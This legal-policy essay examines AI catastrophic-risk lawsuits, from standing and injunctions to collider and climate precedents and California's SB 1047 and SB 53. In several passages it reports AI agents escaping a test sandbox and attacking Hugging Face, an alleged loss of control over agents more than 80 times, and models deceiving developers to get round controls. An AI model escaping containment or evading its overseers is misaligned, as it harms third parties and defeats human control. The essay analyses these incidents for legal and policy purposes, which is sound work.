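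The plaintiffs' evidence is largely what the executives said about safety. Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs also rely on a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

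The companies can argue that they endorsed an idea without agreeing on anything. Nobody in the public exchange set a speed limit or a date, and asking the government to act is lawful. But Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he saw the legal risk. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. That reply could count against him if the companies did make an agreement.

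Good intentions might not protect AI developers from liability either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that this was no defence, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The subscribers do not object to any company slowing down on its own, and they accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, agrees that AI "could kill us all", but he thinks private agreements between the companies make that more likely. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling in the case.

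The lawsuit makes the candour problem worse. If an executive warns of disaster and carries on, people like the nonprofits can use the warning as evidence. Proposing that everyone slow down together gives the subscribers evidence instead. A company could avoid both risks by slowing down alone, but it would then fall behind its competitors.

### Ways to protect honest warnings

In American courts, if a company makes a product safer after an accident, a plaintiff generally cannot use the change to prove that the company had been negligent or the product defective. Without this rule, a company might put off fixing a flaw in its sandbox until the trial was over. OpenAI could therefore improve its containment after the attack on Hugging Face without conceding that it had been careless. But many courts do not extend the rule to a company's report on what went wrong.

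Texas has chosen the opposite policy. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, if a manufacturer notifies a buyer in writing of a defect in its product, the buyer can use the notice in court to prove the defect.

Aviation offers a stronger protection. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes in the United States, and people who sue for damages over a crash cannot use any part of the Board's report on it. The rule is in Title 49 of the U.S. Code and dates from a 1958 law. It lets investigators write frankly about the cause of a crash without deciding who pays for it, and gives airlines less reason to fear helping them.

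Courts have enforced the ban. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a federal judge struck out an entire NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The law firm Cranfill Sumner argues that, at most, the factual parts of such reports are admissible. In practice, the Board lets plaintiffs use its investigators' separate factual reports, which leave out its conclusions about the cause.

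Congress could create a similar investigator for AI accidents and keep its conclusions out of damages suits. The families in the hospital example could still get the logs and the engineer's message, because the aviation rule protects the Board's report but not the airline's files. They could not use the investigator's expert, independent account of the accident in their suit, which would hurt them most if they could not afford their own experts. The rule also would not protect an executive who gives a frank interview before any accident.

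A broader rule could also cover those interviews by barring plaintiffs from using general warnings about AI to prove negligence. This would do plaintiffs little harm, because a general forecast only weakly supports a claim. Extending the rule to internal messages would hurt them much more, because a company could then write down a known fault, ignore it and keep the document from the jury.

The alternative is to make disclosure compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent. Anthropic's prospectus shows that this can work, since its lawyers had reason to prefer silence but securities law required disclosure. California already forbids frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

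Compulsory disclosure works best for checkable facts, such as how many times agents have escaped from tests or what a model did when researchers asked it to help with a biological weapon. It works badly for opinions, such as a chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the executive privately puts it at 25% and tells the public 5%, an inspector would struggle to prove it, and a company that had to report such numbers would probably ask its lawyers to choose them.

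## Whether a court can act before anyone is harmed

A plaintiff who sues before a catastrophe has to persuade a judge to hear a case about something that has not happened, but waiting is risky because the plaintiff may not survive. Lawyers who discussed such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution. A suit's chances depend heavily on which court hears it and who is suing.

### Standing in federal and state courts

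A plaintiff in a federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. The injury can be in the future, but it must be imminent. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue over feared government interception of their calls, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". Some had spent money on precautions, such as travelling to meet people in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

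A suit over human extinction would be hard to pursue in federal court. Nobody can say when the disaster would happen or which company would cause it. If a court ordered one developer to stop, another might cause the disaster instead, so the order might not prevent it.

State courts set their own rules on who can sue. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law, even if they had suffered no harm. Voters changed this after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses without a client. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property because of the challenged practice.

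California's voters borrowed the idea of an injury in fact from federal law, but not the requirement that a court order would remedy the injury, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* (Evans, 2023). The AI companies therefore cannot defeat the nonprofits' standing by arguing that Chinese developers would carry on regardless, although they can still give this as a reason to refuse the injunction.

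Only private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. Bonta can sue OpenAI under the same law without showing a loss, because he acts for the public.

### The nonprofits' diverted staff time

According to Swenson, the four nonprofits say they had to drop other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten. They do not claim that AI has hacked them. The 2023 case shows why they base their claim on the dropped work.

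Aetna, a health insurer, threatened to drop doctors who sent too many patients to specialists outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, thought this interfered with doctors' medical judgement. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising members and writing to regulators. It then sued to stop the policy. Two lower courts ruled that the association had not lost any money or property of its own.

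The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kelli Evans reasoned that staff time has economic value even when salaries are fixed, because an organisation that moves staff to a new problem loses the other work they would have done. The loss can be tiny. At the Lectern's *Justice Evans’s first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) pointed out that the organisation does not have to be a customer or competitor of the company it sues.

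Under the ruling, the organisation must have been pursuing a genuine mission that the practice threatened, and it cannot count the cost of preparing its lawsuit. The medical association could show that it had learned of Aetna's policy at least two years before it sued. The nonprofits filed their complaint less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, so the companies will want to know how much of the work in between was preparation for court. They may also ask what the Alliance for Secure AI gave up to work on AI, and how many hours anyone spent on Meta in particular.

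If the nonprofits can answer that objection, they avoid the problem of imminence almost entirely, because their injury is staff time they have already lost rather than a future catastrophe. But the argument only lets them bring the case. The judge would still have to decide whether the companies had broken the law and whether a freeze was the right response.

Federal courts have become less willing to accept this kind of argument. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone by doctors' groups that had also diverted resources. The Court said an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The companies could argue that California should follow, since Evans had relied partly on older federal cases. But a San Francisco judge has to follow the 2023 ruling unless the state's Supreme Court overrules it. Moving the case to federal court might not help the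 companies either, because a federal judge who found no standing would generally have to send it back.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

A trial can take years, so people who fear an early disaster usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is over. In a federal court they must show that:

- they are likely to win;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
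- the balance of hardship favours them;
- the order is in the public interest.

In 2008, in a case about the effect of naval sonar on whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

California judges consider how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial and how much harm each side would suffer before then. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This helps plaintiffs who fear extinction, since no harm could be greater. But they must have at least some chance of winning at trial, and they have none if the Unfair Competition Law does not forbid building more capable AI, however great the danger.

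To get a preliminary injunction in California, private plaintiffs must also generally provide security, which pays for the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. The judge sets the amount, and four nonprofits could not come close to covering the losses of five AI developers that had to delay new models for a year. Public authorities do not have to provide security, so an attorney general could more easily afford to ask for a preliminary injunction than a charity could.

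### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for the nonprofits' case concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a machine on the border between Switzerland and France that smashes protons together at very high energies. Before the European laboratory CERN first switched it on in 2008, a few critics feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

People who feared that CERN's collider would destroy the Earth sued in several places. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity there under a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short email that gave no reasons. In Germany, a plaintiff tried to make the government use its membership of CERN to keep the collider from running at full power. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected that complaint in 2010. It said a plaintiff must give a coherent account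 of how the experiment would cause the harm, even when the harm alleged is the destruction of the Earth.

In the American case, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued CERN and several US agencies in Hawaii without a lawyer. They relied on a law requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, so winning would only have delayed the collider while officials wrote a report. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because the United States was not involved enough for that law to apply. She accepted that scientists disagreed about the danger and that the debate mattered to people other than physicists, but suggested that it belonged in politics.

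Wagner appealed. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed a brief for nuclear physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, who called the danger purely speculative. They added that the United States paid only 10% of the project's cost, so its withdrawal would not stop the collider. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reported that the judges found Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and had sued a government that did not control the machine.

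No court therefore held a trial on whether the collider was safe. The nonprofits have avoided some of the critics' mistakes. They have lawyers and are suing the companies that build the technology, in the state where most of those companies are based. They can also quote the companies' own leaders warning of danger, whereas CERN's scientists insisted there was none.

### Weighing a tiny chance of losing everything

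In *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, considered what a judge should have done if one of these cases had gone further. He first asked whether a court can stop something merely because it is dangerous. American courts rarely do, partly because the harm is uncertain and partly because there is usually a quicker solution. If a drunk neighbour is firing a gun in his garden, for example, you can call the police, but there is no equivalent service to call about superintelligence.

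Courts sometimes stop dangerous work before anyone is harmed. During the Second World War, a Kentucky coal company was removing the pillars of coal that supported a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a landslide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. An appeal court reversed that decision in 1946, writing that it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

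Taken literally, that rule would ban driving. The obvious alternative is to compare costs and benefits, as Hand's formula does for negligence. A federal judge in Hawaii made a similar comparison in 1997 when he refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Richard Posner, the judge in the railway tank car case, tried comparing costs and benefits for an earlier collider on Long Island that some people also feared could destroy the planet.

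Posner assumed that the machine had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction in each of its ten years, or one in a million in total. He valued a life at only $50,000, on the theory that people demand very little money to accept a tiny risk. Johnson changed two of the numbers slightly and got the opposite answer. The last row of the table keeps Posner's other figures but uses $5 million per life, which Johnson thought was closer to what economists normally use.

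| Figures | Value of the research | Cost of the machine | Average loss from extinction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.5 billion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
| Johnson's, with $35,000 per life | $3 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.18 billion | Gain of $1.1 billion |
| Posner's, with $5 million per life | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $50 billion | Loss of $49.6 billion |

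Posner admitted that his estimate of the benefits was arbitrary. If a judge can reach any result by choosing among plausible numbers, the calculation does not decide the case. The problem would be worse for AI, because estimates of extinction risk range from almost zero to 25% or more, and the possible benefits are much larger than those of a collider.

Even a careful calculation of a tiny risk can mislead. One of CERN's physicists mentioned a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>, which is far too small to worry about if the argument behind it is correct. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) repeats a point made by three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, that the chance of a mistake in such an argument can be much bigger than the calculated risk.

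Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 100 million, which is small but vastly greater than 10<sup>-40</sup>. The one-in-100 figure has some basis, because one study suggested that up to one in 100 life sciences papers might contain errors serious enough to justify withdrawal. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, because nobody knows how dangerous the collider would be if the physicists were wrong.

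### Experts with a stake in the answer

A judge would normally ask an expert, but almost everyone who understood the collider either worked on it or knew people who did. Johnson's solution was for judges to examine the experts instead of the physics. He suggested four questions:

- Is the theory behind the safety claim new, or still changing?
- How likely is an ordinary mistake in the data or the calculations?
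- Could group loyalty have led people to dismiss warnings?
- Do the people who assessed the danger gain if the work continues?

CERN did badly on this test. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that CERN's might. CERN then said any black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. In 2008 CERN turned to a new argument, based partly on observations of dead stars. All five members of its safety panel worked in its own theory division, and one of them later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson thought it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel of its own employees.

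None of this showed that the collider was dangerous, and Johnson said he was not losing sleep over it. His questions help a judge decide how far to trust a reassurance, but they do not give the probability of a disaster. A lot of advanced research depends on complicated arguments by insiders, and Johnson worried that if judges stopped everything they could not understand, frivolous objectors could halt almost any science. He left it to a judge to decide whether to stop the collider.

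AI executives, like CERN's scientists, have an interest in saying that their work is safe. CERN's scientists did say so, but AI executives have warned that their work could be catastrophic. Unless the warnings are marketing, they are more believable than CERN's reassurances were.

Johnson's questions are more damaging to a company's claim that its own next model is safe. The company's employees usually make that assessment, using methods only a few years old, and the company earns money if they find the model safe. A judge could reasonably want an independent check. But predictions of extinction also depend on new and disputed theories, so a judge who applied the questions fairly would distrust those predictions too.

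### Stuart Russell's standard

Russell suggested another way to deal with the lack of a probability in pretrial testimony for Musk's case against OpenAI. In December 2025, a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he replied that people need to be confident that the risk is no worse than the background risk from things like asteroids. He thought humanity might accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year, and said that none of the chief executives' statements suggested a risk anywhere near that low.

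The 1% to 3% a year that OpenAI's lawyer later attributed to him is at least a million times higher than the limit. Even if that estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be far above it. Russell's approach therefore requires only enough evidence to show that the risk exceeds the limit, not a precise number.

Russell's standard works best if the company must prove that its system is safe, as a drug maker must before selling a new medicine. But in a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to prove the danger. If experts on both sides conclude that nobody knows whether the system is safe, a regulator could refuse permission, but a judge would normally have to let the company continue.

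Musk's case did not test this, because nobody was asking Gonzalez Rogers to stop AI development on the grounds that it might kill people.

### Orders that may be too big for a court

Climate cases show that a court can believe the plaintiffs and still refuse to help. In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in *Juliana v. United States*, claiming a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They asked the court to order the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

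In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, accepted that climate change was harming at least some of the plaintiffs and that government policy had contributed to it. But two of the three judges dismissed the case. They thought the climate plan the plaintiffs wanted would involve many policy decisions that belong to elected politicians, and that no federal court had the power to order and supervise it. The third judge compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches.

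Federal courts have kept to that view. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected young people's challenge to how officials discount future climate damage. *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs failed all three parts of the federal standing test. In June the court rejected another case over Trump's orders to increase fossil fuel production. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that the judges found the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders and the remedy beyond their power.

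Young people who sued Montana in state court did better. The state's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", but its legislature had barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as power plants. A judge struck down that ban in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2024. Montana argued that its emissions made little difference to the world's climate, but the court ruled that this did not excuse the state from respecting the plaintiffs' rights.

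The Montana plaintiffs had advantages that the nonprofits lack. They had a written right, they were already suffering from heat and wildfire smoke, and they asked for relief that a judge could grant in a single ruling. The nonprofits are using a general law about business practices to seek an order that a judge might have to supervise for years.

On the other hand, the nonprofits are suing companies, and courts often restrain companies. A judge who ordered Google to stop training a model would not be taking over the work of a government department, as the judges in *Juliana* feared they would. But an injunction is discretionary, so a California judge could still decide, as Gillmor suggested about the collider, that politicians should settle the question. The nonprofits' best reply is that Congress has had years to act and has not, though the companies can answer that this was Congress's choice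 to make.

### From hacking to extinction

The collider had not hurt anybody when its critics went to court, but the nonprofits can point to AI agents that have escaped and attacked other people's computers. These attacks make it much harder to call the danger imaginary, at least for hacking.

Past harm does not by itself justify a court order about future conduct. In 1983 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Adolph Lyons, a driver whom Los Angeles police had choked until he passed out. He could sue for damages, but he could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. The AI plaintiffs have a stronger argument than Lyons did that the harm will recur. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups, companies were soon investigating thousands of other incidents. California alleges that OpenAI lost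 control of its agents more than 80 times. If that is true, more hacking is likely unless something changes.

The step from there to extinction is much longer. In the Kentucky case, everybody could see how a landslide would kill the passengers on a train. To get from the attack on Hugging Face to the death of everyone, a plaintiff has to assume that future systems will be far more capable, will also escape and will do something lethal, and that nobody will be able to stop them. The attack is good evidence that future systems will escape, but little evidence about the other assumptions.

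The failure of the sandbox also counts against OpenAI less directly because, in Johnson's terms, it is evidence of ordinary mistakes by the people whose assurances a judge would have to rely on. It justifies giving less weight to OpenAI's next safety assessment, even if the failure does not show that the next model could kill anyone.

A judge who takes both points seriously could restrict a company without freezing the industry. An order could forbid the company to test agents' hacking skills until an independent expert had approved the sandbox, or require it to report every escape within a day. Hacking that has already happened would support such an order, which would also reduce the danger of a more capable system getting out. The order would fit Bonta's case against OpenAI better than the nonprofits' case against five companies, because nobody has shown that Meta's agents, for example,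 have escaped.

The nonprofits would probably regard that as far too little, since they think no sandbox will hold a superintelligence. But a court could follow a limited order with a broader one. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop a builder from blasting rock beside a neighbour's damaged property, because the neighbour had not shown enough reason to fear irreparable injury. The court invited the neighbour to return if he found more evidence. A judge could say the same to the nonprofits, although this would help them less if the next evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

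## How California's SB 1047 would have imposed liability, and what replaced it

The nonprofits in San Francisco are relying on a general law about business practices because California has no statute against releasing an AI model that could cause a catastrophe. In August 2024 the legislature passed a bill that would have created one, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer before its model hurt anyone.

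The executives' warnings helped the bill through the legislature. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) answered that industry leaders had publicly said the opposite, and quoted the 2023 statement on extinction. Legislators could rely on that statement even though a judge might exclude it as speculation, because they can act on a danger without proof of it.

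### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, state officials could have changed the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum, which would only have risen with inflation.

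Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
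- other harm of similar gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test it for dangerous abilities and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

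The ban on unreasonable risk would not have applied to a model the developer was only training or testing. After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, the attorney general would have had to argue that a test in an insecure sandbox was not a "reasonable evaluation", or rely on a more general duty of care that began before training.

Only the attorney general could have enforced these safety duties. He could have sought an injunction before any harm occurred, but a financial penalty would have required a violation that had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $200 million, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The court could also have awarded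 damages, including punitive damages.

The bill also dealt with companies that move their riskiest work into a subsidiary with no money. If a group had deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability, the court could make the whole group pay.

### How the liability clauses changed

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have excused a developer from most of its safety duties if the developer certified that it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. An executive who knowingly certified something false would have committed perjury.

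In July Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee that it would not support the bill without major changes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) attacked the perjury clause because executives would have been swearing to guesses about risk. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published the statement on extinction.

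| Clause | February 2024 | August 2024 | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol would prevent critical harm | Reasonable care | Anthropic |
| Penalties | Available without proof of harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Certificates | Under penalty of perjury | An unsworn statement of compliance | Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz |
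| Deleting a model | The court could order it | Not mentioned | Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz |
| Quality of the safety protocol | Officials would consider it when drafting jury instructions | The court would consider it when judging reasonable care | Anthropic |

The rule on injunctions, by contrast, became looser. The February text allowed them only in response to harm or an imminent threat, and the final text dropped that condition. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this "a vector for overreach". Calvin answered that California's courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

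### Why it was not strict liability

Many opponents believed the bill would make developers pay for any disaster involving their models. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which a coalition of business groups sent to legislators before the final vote, compared a model to an engine. It said the bill would make the engine's designer "automatically liable" for a dangerous car that somebody else built around it.

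Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable only if it had failed to do something the bill required. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm, as negligence law does. A developer that had tested its model properly and added sensible safeguards would have owed nothing if a terrorist had found a way around them. Some duties, such as publishing a safety protocol, were absolute, but any careful company could have met them.

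The coalition also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer could not rule out a critical harm. Under the bill it could be, because the bill banned only unreasonable risks, but it left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable.

Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument, that SB 1047 created new liability even if it was not strict. Anthropic described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". Both were partly right. Californians could already sue over injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the bill left that right alone, but it would have added several things:

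- **A definite duty.** SB 1047 would have made clear that developers had to guard against the worst crimes, so judges would have had less room to dismiss a case for lack of a duty.
- **Action before an injury.** Negligence law normally waits for somebody to get hurt.
- **Compulsory testing.** A developer could not have avoided evidence of danger by declining to look for it.
- **A statute for victims to cite.** Although victims could not have sued under SB 1047 itself, they could have used a violation as evidence of negligence. This would have helped them most with specific failures, such as having no way to shut a model down. If the violation was a lack of reasonable care, they would have had to prove carelessness anyway.

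### A $600 million cyberattack

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and criminals had used a covered model to attack California's water companies, causing $600 million of damage but injuring nobody. The developer had spent $200 million on computing power to train the model and had not broken the law before.

The attorney general would have to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, for example by releasing the model with poor safeguards, and that this caused the damage. He would also have to connect the failure to a risk of critical harm. Because water systems are critical infrastructure, he could do that by showing that the model carried out the attack or gave the criminals precise instructions. The developer would reply that its safeguards were reasonable, or that the criminals would have succeeded without its model.

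The target of the attack matters more here than the $500 million threshold. The developer's duty was to guard against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the attorney general could have sought a penalty even if the attack had happened to cost only $400 million. But if the criminals had attacked a chain of clothes shops, even $600 million of damage might not have counted as critical harm unless the model had acted largely on its own.

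A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the danger. A developer that promised to test whether its model could attack water systems, then skipped the test to meet a release date, would probably lose. But a developer that followed a weak protocol could lose too. Illinois' SB 3444, by contrast, could have protected a developer that followed a weak protocol, unless the developer had been reckless.

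Under SB 1047, a developer's annual statement of compliance would have been far more useful to the attorney general than a chief executive's remark that AI has a 25% chance of going very badly. The remark would have added little because it would not show what was wrong with the safeguards. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the statement, which had to assess what critical harms the model might cause and whether the protocol might fail to prevent them. SB 1047 would therefore have forced companies to produce a senior executive's warning about a specific model, which plaintiffs usually lack.

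The penalty could not exceed $20 million, a thirtieth of the damage. The clause on damages set no limit and might have cost the developer much more, but it did not say whose losses the attorney general could claim. The attorney general would have needed clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud to win punitive damages. The signed statement could also have helped prove this if it showed that senior people knew the safeguards were inadequate and released the model anyway.

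### What developers said about liability

Anthropic argued in July 2024 that AI differs from other tools that criminals use because a developer can train a model to refuse to help, while a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using one of its laptops to plan an attack. Anthropic therefore wanted the state to let companies write their own protocols and hold them responsible if a bad protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It liked that companies could ignore the danger "at their own peril" if they did not believe in it. After the August amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

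OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should deal with threats to national security and that state rules would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It did not object to the liability clauses, so it is hard to tell how much it minded being liable. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 two years later suggests that it did mind, and that it could accept a state law on catastrophic harm if the law limited developers' liability.

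Meta's objections bore more directly on liability. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and imposed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Without agreed standards, it is harder for a company to know what reasonable care requires. But companies already face that problem under negligence law, and SB 1047 at least specified what a court would consider.

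The objection about open models was stronger. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, critics feared Meta would stop releasing its models' weights, which many start-ups use because they cannot afford to train their own. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source. The final bill did not require developers to shut down copies they no longer controlled, and it excluded harm that their models had not materially helped to cause. But it still required them to take reasonable care over what others might do with modified copies. If safeguards are easy to remove, the only reasonable precaution for a dangerous model may be to keep the weights private.

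### Newsom's veto

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill partly because of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". Newsom gave other reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky.

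His first criticism was fair, since officials could not have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train. The second was less convincing, because a harmless use does not make a model safe. The same model that helps one customer write a birthday message can help another write malicious software.

The veto message does not mention liability, so it is weak evidence that Newsom thought developers should not be liable. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

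### SB 53 and the duty to tell the truth

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a new bill that turned the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom signed that bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

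SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so the $600 million cyberattack would be too small to qualify.

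The most important difference is that SB 53 imposes no general duty to take reasonable care and does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but not if that framework is weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For the developer in the example, $1 million is a twentieth of the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047.

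SB 53 roughly follows two of the three proposals Anthropic made in July 2024. It requires companies to publish their protocols and lets the state punish dishonesty about them. Anthropic also wanted developers to share liability if an inadequate protocol contributed to a catastrophe, but SB 53 leaves that to ordinary negligence law.

Developers must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had asked for in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). But the definition of an incident is narrow. According to Mayer Brown (2025), loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get round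 the developer's controls, but only if the deception took place outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. SB 1047 would have required a report if controls failed badly enough to increase the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

Under SB 53, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also bars frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

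Most of the famous warnings therefore fall outside the ban. Amodei's figure of 25%, for example, was about AI in general, and it would be hard to show that he did not believe it. The ban fits reassurances about a company's own models better. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public about only some of the times it lost control of agents. If that account misled people about a catastrophic risk, it is the kind of statement SB 53 prohibits. In theory, a company could also break the law by exaggerating its own model's danger to impress investors.

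Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. A private plaintiff might still try to sue over a violation under the Unfair Competition Law, as Stop Youth Addiction did over violations of the criminal law on cigarette sales. The companies would argue that legislators wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well SB 53 is working, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, as Kilpatrick Townsend notes. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required, which OpenAI denied. Bonta's November suit against the company relied on more general laws, which let him seek an injunction as well as penalties. The audits under SB 813, which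 California passed in 2026, are optional, whereas SB 1047 would have required one every year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California enacted SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The version New York's legislature had passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

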